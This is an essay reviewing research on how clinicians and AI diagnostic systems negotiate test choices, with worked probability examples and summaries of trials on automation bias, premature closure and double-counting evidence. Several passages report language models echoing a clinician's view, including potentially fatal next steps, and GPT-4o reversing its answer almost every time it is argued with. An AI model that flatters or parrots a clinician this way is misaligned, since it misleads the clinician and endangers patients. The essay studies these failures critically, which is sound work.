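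The next step for MAI-DxO is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patient outcomes, and describes the hospital study as planned. 박 reports that work on it has begun, with real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. According to Begeek, the study aims to compare the system's recommendations with those of physicians.

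The study is not fully independent of the *Science* paper, because the emergency cases in that paper also came from Beth Israel Deaconess. Good results there would be weak evidence for similar results at hospitals with different patients and test-ordering habits.

A comparison of recommendations would also lack results for any test that MAI-DxO proposed but the physician did not order. Researchers could count such disagreements, and specialists could judge which plan was better, but the patient's outcome would reflect only the physician's choice. To measure the benefit, the hospital would have to randomly assign some clinicians or patients to receive the system's proposals, then compare the tests ordered, the time to the correct diagnosis and the patients' health in the two groups.

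## How do a clinician and a system agree on a test?

BloodLink listed tests, the physician added or removed some, and the program had no further part in the decision. Agreeing on a test can also take several exchanges, in which the system shows its ranking and reasons, the clinician objects or adds something, and the system calculates a new ranking.

Clinicians negotiate in this way even with software that can't respond. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians each decided how to treat four patients with sepsis, and an AI model gave them advice for three of the patients. Twelve took parts of the advice and left the rest, for example by agreeing to a drug but changing the dose or postponing it. Seven ignored the advice. Three followed it completely when they were unsure and didn't follow it otherwise, and two let it influence every decision.

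### What the clinician can change

A clinician who doesn't simply accept a proposed test may have quite different reasons, and each calls for a different correction.

| Clinician's response | What the system should change |
|---|---|
| Rules the test out as unsafe, unavailable or unwanted by the patient | The list of tests, or the cost of that test |
| Orders another test instead | The probabilities, once the result arrives |
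| Adds a finding the system lacks | The probabilities, and then every test's score |
| Adds a diagnosis | The list of diagnoses, the probabilities and the scores |
| Objects that the result wouldn't affect treatment | The benefits and harms used to value the test |

For the patient with a 30% probability of disease, a system that uses expected information gain proposes test B ahead of test A. Suppose B is a needle biopsy, and the clinician refuses it because the patient takes a blood thinner and could bleed. The system removes B from the list, leaves the probability at 30% and proposes A. It also shows that a positive result on A would raise the probability to 56% and a negative result would lower it to 5.8%. The clinician orders A, and it comes back negative.

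B would now be the useful next test, because a positive result would lead to treatment. With the benefits and harms used earlier, it is worth 0.32 units to a patient at 5.8%, before counting the risk of bleeding. If the clinician has banned B, the system has nothing more to propose. If the clinician has instead entered the bleeding risk as a harm, the system can weigh it against the benefit. A 1% chance of a bleed that does 20 units of harm is an expected harm of 0.2 units, so B is still worth doing. At a 3% chance, the expected harm is 0.6 units, which outweighs the benefit. The clinician might also stop the blood thinner for a few days and do the biopsy then, so the system should distinguish a postponed test from a banned one.

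Adding a diagnosis takes more work because the system has to reconsider earlier findings. Suppose the clinician suspects a second disease after test A comes back positive. Before the test, that disease had a probability of 10%, taken from the 70% of patients without the first disease, and it also makes A positive 90% of the time. After the positive result, the correct probabilities are 50% for the first disease and 17% for the second. A system that added the second disease at 10% would ignore the evidence from A.

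### When a refusal is evidence

In the exchange above, the refusal of B is not evidence about whether the patient is sick, but a system that learns from records could treat it as evidence. Suppose clinicians refused B for 20% of past patients without the disease and 10% of those with it, mostly because the patient looked well. The system would learn that a refusal halves the odds of disease and would lower this patient's probability from 30% to 18%. After the negative A, it would report 3.0% instead of 5.8% and value B at 0.14 units instead of 0.32. With the harm from bleeding set at 0.2 units, it would then drop a test that is still worth doing. MedAction's instruction to treat an unavailable test as a reason to consider other diagnoses could lead to the same mistake.

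A clinician's reason for refusing a test can still be evidence about the disease. For example, a patient on a blood thinner is less likely to have a blood clot, so the system should lower the probability of a clot even if the clinician accepts B.

A clinician may also refuse a test because the disease seems unlikely. The system should lower the disease's probability if that opinion rests on something missing from the record, such as how the patient looks. Lowering it because of a normal temperature that is already in the record would count the same finding twice. A refusal alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the system has to prompt the clinician for a reason and, where possible, record it as a finding.

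*HAIformer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats a doctor's choice of question as information. The system questions patients online and calls in a doctor when its own questions repeatedly get no useful answer. After the doctor asks about a symptom, such as a stuffy nose, the system gives that symptom extra weight in choosing its next question. It reached up to 91.2% accuracy with 18.9% human effort. However, in the experiments on existing datasets, the researchers simulated the doctors using the correct answers, so a simulated doctor's question could be a better clue than a real doctor's. They also ran a clinical study with real doctors, in which they report that HAIformer outperformed both the AI and the manual systems.

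### Who knows what

In the simplest arrangement, the clinician selects the reason for testing, called the indication, and the system suggests a set of tests. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* (2020) describes a trial of this arrangement with 280 Belgian general practitioners, who chose indications such as fatigue or gout. Test orders became more appropriate. But such a system bases its suggestions only on the indication, so the physician has to make every adjustment for the individual patient.

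A system connected to the full record has much more information, but some is still missing. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* wanted to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One would have used those examinations to settle a disagreement with the AI about how much fluid to give. Others wanted to know how ill the patient looked.

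A disagreement between the clinician and the system can point to a useful test. If the treatment threshold is 10%, and the clinician puts the probability of disease at 5% while the system puts it at 30%, the two estimates lead to different treatment decisions. A test that could bring both estimates to the same side of the threshold is worth considering, even if each estimate alone seems clear enough to act on.

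### Six clinicians and SepsisLab

Zhang and colleagues designed their version of SepsisLab after asking clinicians why they ignored the sepsis alert they already had. They interviewed five physicians and a nurse at one hospital, who had 4 to 17 years' experience in emergency, intensive or internal medicine. All six had used the Epic Sepsis Module, part of a widely used electronic record system. The module calculates a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

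The alert often came too late because the module needs recorded data, and little is on record when a patient first arrives. Some alerts appeared just after a physician had diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics. An emergency physician estimated that a department relying on the alert would run three to four hours behind its own doctors.

The clinicians also considered most alerts wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 87%, which probably means that 87% of alerts were false. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to each one, and a silenced alert could return within half an hour. The emergency physician already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour.

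They also could not make sense of the score. An obvious case of sepsis sometimes scored lower than a doubtful one. The software showed how much each factor contributed to the score, but this breakdown was so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about it.

The physicians' remaining complaint was that the score didn't tell them what to do next. One wanted help with what to order and when. Another objected that the module tried to make the diagnosis for him. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the software competed with physicians over the final decision when it could have helped them gather information.

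The prototype shows the patient's past risk as a solid line and the predicted risk as a dashed one, with a grey band for uncertainty. Beside the graph, it ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. When the clinician selects a test, a red line and band show how its result might change the prediction. The clinician can select several tests to see their combined effect before ordering any.

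The same six people then tried the prototype for about 30 minutes each, thinking aloud. It contained ten records from MIMIC-III, five of patients with sepsis and five of patients without it. All six liked the graph of risk over time and said they would use the test recommendations. The nurse thought a recommended test would make a better alert than the existing one because it contained information. Two physicians said the previews helped them understand what the model recommended and why.

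Some also doubted that such a complex model would be reliable. One physician warned against giving too much information at once and suggested revealing it in steps. This concern is realistic because a physician with 20 patients would get 100 suggestions if the system proposed five tests for each. The ranking can also change whenever new data arrive.

These reactions are weak evidence that SepsisLab would improve care. The researchers recruited the participants through colleagues and acquaintances, and built the prototype to address these same participants' complaints. Nobody measured which tests the participants would have ordered with and without the prototype, how long they took or whether they diagnosed sepsis correctly. The prototype also wasn't part of the hospital's record system, so it never interrupted anyone at work.

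Clinicians may rate an AI more favourably without changing their decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it showed which measurements had influenced its advice. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether or not the advice came with an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

### What a preview should show

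SepsisLab's previews could also mislead. One physician described a score rising from 5 to 15 with the suggested result, and found this more meaningful than a score alone. Such a rise shows the risk under one possible result, unless the system's estimates are inconsistent, but a clinician could easily take it for a forecast. If the estimates are consistent, the average risk across a test's possible results equals the risk before the test, so a preview of that average would show no change.

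A safer preview would show each possible result separately, with its probability and what the clinician would do next. For test A, it would show a 48% chance of a result that supports treatment and a 52% chance of one that doesn't. For test B, it would show that treatment is the better choice either way. A narrowing band hides this difference and would make B look like the better test.

### "I will order those labs"

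When asked about the idea of recommended tests, one physician in the SepsisLab study said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Zhang and colleagues quote this as a sign that the prototype felt like a collaborator. But a clinician who responds this way doesn't negotiate at all, which comes close to automation bias.

The remark came from a short session with a prototype, and the physician may have had cheap, routine blood tests in mind. But he was talking about tests the model needed, which the patient doesn't always need. SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they would reduce the uncertainty in its prediction. A physician who ordered whatever it suggested would send the patient who takes a blood thinner for biopsy B, even though the result couldn't change the treatment.

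Physicians can accept most of a system's suggestions without their orders becoming more appropriate. An abstract listed by Stanford Health Care describes a simulated record system that recommended clinical orders. When suggestions were available, physicians used them in 98% of cases, and about 95% of physicians agreed that the system would be useful. Their orders were about as appropriate as those entered without it.

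### Asking for the smallest panel

A clinician can also start the discussion by setting the goal. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sketches an agent that helps pathologists choose stains, the chemical treatments that show what kind of cell a tumour is made of. In the paper's example, a liver biopsy contains a cancer of unknown origin, and the pathologist has only one block of tissue to test.

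The agent reads the draft report, the patient's history and the stains already done. It looks up suitable stains in approved references and checks which ones the local laboratory offers. It then proposes a panel, with a reason and a source for each stain. The pathologist can approve, modify or reject the panel, and the agent orders only what the pathologist approves. If a recommended stain isn't available locally, the agent can name a substitute or suggest sending the tissue elsewhere, so the pathologist learns that a better test exists.

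The pathologist might also ask for the smallest panel that reliably separates a bile-duct cancer from a lung cancer that has spread. This saves tissue but limits the question to two diagnoses. Suppose each has a probability of 45% and other cancers make up the remaining 10%. A panel that separates the two perfectly could still give a misleading answer for one patient in ten. The agent should accept the narrower goal, but keep the other 10% in its estimates and point out what the small panel would miss.

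The design is a simplified sketch, and Ngo and colleagues report no trial of it. If the clinician rejects a panel, the workflow only notes that nothing was ordered. A working system would need to request a reason and offer another panel.

### Making the disagreement visible

A clinician and a system may have the same facts and still disagree about what they mean. *ASCODI* (Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Bielefeld University that is meant to reveal such differences. It is for neurologists trying to find out why a patient briefly lost consciousness, where most of the evidence comes from conversation.

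The physician and the system share a dashboard of findings and possible diagnoses. The physician drags each finding to the diagnosis it supports or contradicts, which gives the system a record of how the physician is using the evidence. The physician can ask which symptoms the current diagnoses leave unexplained, or why the system rates a diagnosis less likely. The design also calls for the system to suggest unexplored questions and to warn a physician who is about to reject a plausible diagnosis or settle on a poorly supported one. The physician can overrule any warning.

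Battefeld and colleagues also want the system to infer from the physician's actions whether the physician is showing a bias, such as neglecting evidence against a favoured diagnosis. They had not finished the model for this when they published the design. The system could wrongly infer a bias when a physician disregards a finding for a good reason that isn't on the dashboard, such as doubts about a witness's reliability. It would be better for the system to ask about the neglected finding than to announce a bias.

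### Rules for several rounds

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, let the user set limits on how the system may err during an exchange. In each round, the person lists possible answers and the system replies with a list of its own. The method controls two kinds of error:

- **Counterfactual harm:** the person had the correct answer, but the system's list leaves it out.
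- **Failure of complementarity:** the person missed the correct answer, and the system's list misses it too.

The user decides when each rule applies. Harm might mean leaving out a correct diagnosis that the physician lists now, has listed for two rounds in a row, or has ever listed.

The system keeps a diagnosis on its list if one minus the diagnosis's probability is no higher than a threshold. There is one threshold for diagnoses the person has listed and another for the rest. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70, it would keep a diagnosis the physician had listed at any probability of 5% or more, but would add a new one only at 30% or more. Once the correct answer to a case is known, the system adjusts each threshold:

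new threshold = max(0, old threshold + η × (error − target))

The error is 1 if the system broke the rule in that case and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, an error raises the threshold by 0.095, and a case without an error lowers it by 0.005.

Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases the error rate is at most the target plus (1 + η) ÷ (ηT), no matter how the person behaves. In this example, the limit is 6.1% after 1,000 cases but 16% after 100. The error rate is calculated over all cases, including those in which the rule never applied. If physicians had the correct diagnosis on their list in only half the cases, a 5% rate overall would allow the system to leave it out in 10% of that half.

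The researchers tried the method on simulated diagnoses in which one language model played the physician and saw the patient's demographics and first symptoms, while a second model saw further evidence. They also ran an experiment in which 50 people estimated the number of shapes in a picture they had seen for one second. In one version, participants who had the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the system left it out and 5.1% when the system included it. In another, participants who had missed the right answer found it 35.8% of the time when the system included it and 6.4% when it didn't. Harder pictures may explain part of these gaps, but participants randomly assigned to a version with a looser harm target also abandoned correct answers more often.

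Counting shapes is very different from diagnosis, and the method needs the correct answer after every case, which a hospital may learn late or never. The method is even harder to apply to choosing tests, because several tests may be reasonable and there is often no single correct choice to check against.

### Advice during or after the physician's own reasoning

The timing of a system's advice may affect whether a clinician has an independent view to negotiate with. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, which they could revise after seeing suggestions from a system called PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's suggestions together with the case.

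| Who made the diagnosis | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Residents alone | 23.4% |
| Junior specialists alone | 34.6% |
| Junior specialists, advice afterwards | 47.6–56.1% |
| Junior specialists, advice during | 45.1–59.8% |
| Residents, advice during | 48.8–62.2% |
| PULSE alone | 57.3% |

Both arrangements helped, but none of the physicians who received advice afterwards did better than PULSE alone. Their answers also matched PULSE's more closely (correlations of 0.72–0.88) than those of physicians who had the advice from the start (0.29–0.75). Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians move towards the system's answer when advice comes late, but treat early advice as one source of ideas among several. The groups had only five and six people, so individual differences could also explain the gap.

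*Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment, suggests the opposite. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing its advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The two studies used different tasks, and neither let participants choose tests, so the best time to show a test recommendation remains unknown.

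The order also affects the system if it is a language model that reads the clinician's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians worked with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs, then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. The AI had instructions to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's proposed next steps fully matched the clinician's in 52% of sampled cases when it went second and in 24% when it went first. For the three leading diagnoses, the figures were 48% and 3%.

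Some of that agreement therefore probably came from the system repeating the clinician's view, an effect that *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also examines. A developer can prevent this by having the system rank the tests before it receives the clinician's choice. The clinician could likewise name a test before seeing the ranking. The two proposals would then be independent. The system could then recalculate using any new facts the clinician adds, without treating the clinician's preference as a fact about the patient.

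## How do errors pass between the clinician and the system?

If a system merely repeats a clinician's view, the clinician may mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Errors can also pass from the system to the clinician. Because diagnosis proceeds one test at a time, an early error in either direction affects the choice of later tests as well as the diagnosis.

### A disease missing from the list

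Suppose 1,000 patients have chest pain and breathlessness. 400 have pneumonia, 300 have heart failure and 300 have a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). The table gives invented figures for how often each of three available tests is abnormal. Within each disease, the tests' errors are independent.

| Test | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for heart strain | 20% | 90% | 60% |
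| Blood test for infection | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| CT scan of the lung arteries | 5% | 5% | 95% |

A system that lists all three diseases would start with the CT scan, because the scan has the highest expected information gain: 0.62 bits, compared with 0.33 for the infection test and 0.28 for the heart-strain test.

Now suppose the system leaves the clot off its list. It then gives pneumonia a probability of 57% and heart failure 43%. The CT scan is abnormal equally often in both diseases, so its expected information gain is zero. The heart-strain test now scores highest, at 0.39 bits.

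A patient has a clot, but the list of possible diseases doesn't include it. The heart-strain test comes back abnormal, and the system raises the probability of heart failure to 77%. It then proposes the infection test, and a normal result raises that probability to 96%. If the system stops at 95%, it proposes no more tests. With all three diseases on the list, the same results would have given heart failure 55% and the clot 42%, and the CT scan would have been the obvious next step.

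Of the 300 patients with a clot, 144 would have these results. Another 24 would have the opposite results, and the system would give them a 97% probability of pneumonia. It would give a high probability to the wrong diagnosis for 168 of the 300, even though both tests distinguish pneumonia from heart failure well.

Test results can reveal that a disease is missing from the system's list if nothing on the list explains them well. In 96 of the 300 patients, both blood tests would be normal, which happens in only 8% of patients with pneumonia and 7% of those with heart failure. A system could respond by adding diseases to its list. But an abnormal heart-strain test with a normal infection test is common in heart failure (63%), so the 144 patients with those results would trigger no warning.

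Giving the missing disease even a small starting probability can prevent the error. If the system had started with the clot at 5%, the same two results would have left heart failure at 88% and the clot at 8%. The system would then have continued testing, with an expected gain of 0.25 bits from the CT scan. Decision2Care likewise started pulmonary embolism at 5% in the patient without a gallbladder, and the scans could then raise it. Bao and colleagues chose their illustrative cases from runs in which a test replaced a wrong leading diagnosis with the right one, so these cases show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

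Bao and colleagues also included "other" alongside the 12 diseases when they tracked Decision2Care's list. Such an entry reserves some probability for diseases outside the 12, but it doesn't indicate which test to do next. They calculated these lists after each run, so "other" did not affect the test orders.

### How often models recover

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the long-term treatment plan. In every round, the model requested findings one at a time and then gave a diagnosis. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. The models obtained about 57% of the available findings in each of the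 first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when genetic results mattered most.

The 65.6% of wrong first-round diagnoses that were still wrong in the third round overstates the models' tendency to keep early mistakes. The third round required a more precise diagnosis, often including the genetic subtype, and 50.8% of the diagnoses that were right in the first round also fell short in the third. Braitsch and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but their counts give 65.6% and 49.2%. Models also differed widely in how many early errors they corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

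A clinician would have had trouble spotting the models' diagnostic errors from their reasoning. Of the reasoning texts the researchers scored, 91% met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, yet fewer than half of all diagnoses in the first and third rounds were fully correct. A text can explain the known findings well without mentioning a needed test that nobody requested.

The opening findings can also lead a system to miss a second disease. *CLIMB* (2026) covers patients with two conditions at once. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, although it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. This could happen if a model treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive, because evidence for one then counts against the other.

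A broader list of possible diagnoses early on may help. *DIPSY* (2026), a study of psychiatric interviews by language models, describes models that gathered evidence for their working diagnosis and then settled on the wrong disorder. Among interviews that ended with the right diagnosis, those whose early lists included more of the plausible candidates needed fewer further questions, though easier cases might explain both the better lists and the shorter interviews. In another psychiatric benchmark, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), models were less accurate when they diagnosed prematurely than when they had enough information.

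In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. On questions in the style of the US licensing examination, the models picked a wrong option 55–81% of the time. Instructions that encouraged them to decline lowered the average rate of wrong picks from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it then got fewer of the answerable questions right.

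In that experiment the researchers supplied the faulty list, but a diagnostic system usually has to write its own list, and models seem to be weak at this. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses.

*VeriDx* (2026) proposes a separate program to check the list of diagnoses. The program compares each diagnosis with a stored profile of that disease and can add an important look-alike, request a missing test or delay the final diagnosis. It treats a finding that nobody has looked for as unknown, not as absent. In the three-disease example, if the profile of heart failure named lung clots as a look-alike, the program would put the clot back on the list. If no profile named it, the program would miss the clot too.

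### From the clinician to the system

The clinician can also leave out the right disease. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft measured how models respond to a clinician's notes, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed partly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model worked on every case under three conditions: alone, with an expert's notes that included the right diagnosis, and with notes that left it out, written as if by an inexperienced clinician. The inexperienced clinician's notes also recommended next steps that could delay the work-up or harm the patient. The researchers ran each case 20 times per condition and told the models to do their own analysis.

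After seeing the expert's notes, models had at least three next steps in common with the clinician in 53.8% of runs, up from 20.3%. They also listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. A model could achieve much of this gain by copying, because the expert's notes contained the answer.

The right diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average when the notes came from the inexperienced clinician. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, one of the older models, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting.

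Models also repeated the harmful next steps. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, an average of 32.1% appeared in at least one of a model's 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. A clinician who asks once is therefore less likely to see a given dangerous step than the 32.1% suggests. There were also few potentially fatal steps, probably 27, judging from the percentages for individual models.

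The researchers tested two main kinds of safeguard. One is to run a model many times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This reduced the 32.1% to 5.3% and kept an average of 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. The filter could be a poor choice when a disease is missing from the list, because the one test that would reveal it may appear in only a few runs.

The other safeguard is to tell the model that the clinician is inexperienced or unsure. The inexperienced clinician's notes had lowered GPT-5's rate of listing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" closed this gap without losing the benefit of good notes. But such statements did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps. The researchers also recommend getting the model's answer first, especially with models that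 readily agree with the clinician.

A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When GPT-5 with extra reasoning had given a wrong diagnosis and the researchers argued for the right one, it changed its answer only 26–28% of the time. When it had given the right diagnosis and they argued for a plausible wrong one, it changed its answer 6–7% of the time. GPT-4o changed its answer in 100% and 97% of these cases, respectively, so a clinician could learn almost nothing from its agreement.

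*Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) tested five models on 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. When the models received several resident physicians' combined lists of possible diagnoses, they included the right diagnosis more often and ranked it first more often. A single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes made a model less accurate.

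The two studies are compatible if the main factor is whether the physicians' list contains the right diagnosis. If each of five physicians independently has a 30% chance of listing it, at least one will do so 83% of the time, which gives a model a good list to choose from. The gain would be smaller in practice, because physicians with similar training tend to miss the same diseases. A system in a clinic also usually gets only one clinician's view, and Lam and colleagues' results for that case were mixed. Neither study gave the model a new test result that could have exposed a mistake.

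### From the system to the clinician

Physicians also do worse when a system gives them bad advice. The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

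If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But both groups had access to advice, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. The group with altered advice may have scored lower because the errors misled them, because they lacked the good advice the other group had, or both.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those without these cues, so some of the harm from bad advice seems preventable.

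The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

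Comparing how physicians perform with right and wrong advice can mislead if the AI makes its mistakes on the hardest cases. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, therefore also had physicians read chest X-rays without advice. Each of the 69 participants saw 12 X-rays, and the AI was right about two-thirds of them.

| X-rays | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with the AI's diagnosis |
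|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 45% | 64% |
| AI was wrong | 24% | 27% |

Correct advice from the AI helped physicians considerably, and wrong advice did no measurable harm. The X-rays that the AI misread were also hard for physicians working without it. These figures don't support Solomon and colleagues' suggestion that physicians trusted the AI too much, but the estimates are imprecise, so moderate harm remains possible.

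Comparing each person's answers with and without AI helps show when the advice changed a diagnosis. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its error in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong. The other 12 changed from right to wrong. Across all 5,264 diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right.

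The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Of 560 judgements with AI advice, 38 changed from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Under time pressure, harmful changes were no more frequent, but the estimates were further from the truth.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients with or without an assistant that suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong,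 the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the doctor couldn't. The advice could therefore account for only the difference of 17 percentage points, which might itself be due to chance.

These experiments mainly measured diagnoses and readings of images, not the choice of tests. The trial with ChatGPT-4o assessed the next diagnostic steps, but only as part of a combined score. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, the doctors couldn't order laboratory tests or scans. The study of clinician input measured the next steps proposed by the models, not those chosen by clinicians.

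*Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* provides more direct evidence from a Belgian trial, in which suggesting tests did not increase diagnostic errors. The trial tested ordinary decision support rather than deliberately bad suggestions, so it can't show how often physicians would notice that an important test was missing.

### Counting the same findings twice

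Even when the system is correct, a physician can make an error by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose test A comes back negative for the patient who started at 30%, leaving a 5.8% probability of disease. The system uses the same result and also reports 5.8%, so its report adds no new evidence. But a physician who treats the report as an independent opinion applies the negative result a second time and lowers the probability to 0.9%.

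With the benefits and harms used earlier, test B is worth 0.32 units when the probability of disease is 5.8%, but only 0.005 units when it is 0.9%. The physician would probably stop testing and miss the 21 sick patients whom test B would have found out of every 1,000 who started with a 30% probability.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It resembles treating two related tests as independent, except that one of the "tests" is the system's opinion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse when it makes advice harmful. They start from the marginal value of the advice, which is the most it could improve decisions beyond what the human already knows:

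marginal value = value of human and AI information together − value of human information alone

They then subtract a penalty for how the human actually uses the advice. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the human decides better without the AI. In the example, the marginal value is zero because the human and the AI both have only the result of test A. The penalty averages 0.16 units per patient across all 1,000 patients, not counting the cost of test B.

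Whether the AI's advice helps depends on how much of the AI's information the physician already has. With little overlap, even a physician who treats the two sources as independent benefits from the advice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes that physician's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong AI improves them. With high overlap, giving the physician the advice is never the best option. The physician does better deciding alone while the AI is weak, and the AI does better deciding alone once it is strong enough.

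These conclusions follow from the assumption that the physician always treats the two sources as independent. A physician who knows which findings the system used can avoid this mistake, and Amin and colleagues argue that learning to use AI better would extend the range in which humans should stay involved. The model also covers only one piece of advice, but in stepwise diagnosis the overlap changes with every result that the physician and the system both see.

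The overlap can also include the clinician's own opinion. A physician who enters a suspicion of heart failure and then takes the system's agreement as confirmation may be counting that suspicion twice.

### Is a proposed test safer than a proposed diagnosis?

A wrong diagnosis can lead straight to the wrong treatment, whereas a poorly chosen test first produces new evidence from the patient. That evidence can contradict the system, as the scans did for the patient without a gallbladder. Often, a poor proposal leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary blood test. The physician also still makes the diagnosis, and may be less likely to fix on one disease if the system hasn't named one.

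A test result can correct the system only if the test distinguishes the true disease from the suspected one. In the three-disease example, both blood tests gave real information about the patient, yet together they raised the estimated probability of heart failure to 96%. A physician would probably approve both tests, as reviewers approved most of ACTMED's choices, because each is reasonable for someone with chest pain and breathlessness.

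To notice the missing CT scan, the physician has to think of a disease that isn't on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from settings such as aviation that people who rely on automation follow its bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. In the experiment in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or a colleague. The paper suggests that a proposed diagnosis may also lead physicians to look for features that fit it. A proposed heart-strain test could have the same effect by implying heart failure without naming it.

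An omitted test is also harder to notice afterwards. If nobody orders the CT scan, the record contains no result that contradicts the diagnosis of heart failure, and the hospital will count that diagnosis as correct unless someone later discovers the clot.

Test advice is probably safer when the physician has already made a separate list of possible diagnoses and can see the system's whole list, because a missing disease is then easier to notice. Without those lists, a series of reasonable tests may be harder to question than an explicit diagnosis, which the physician can compare with the findings. Researchers could test this by leaving the true disease off a system's list, randomly assigning physicians to see either its proposed tests or its leading diagnosis, and counting how many in each group still order the test that reveals the disease.

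### Loss of skill

Physicians who rely on a system for long enough may also become worse at noticing omissions. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging active reasoning and checking.

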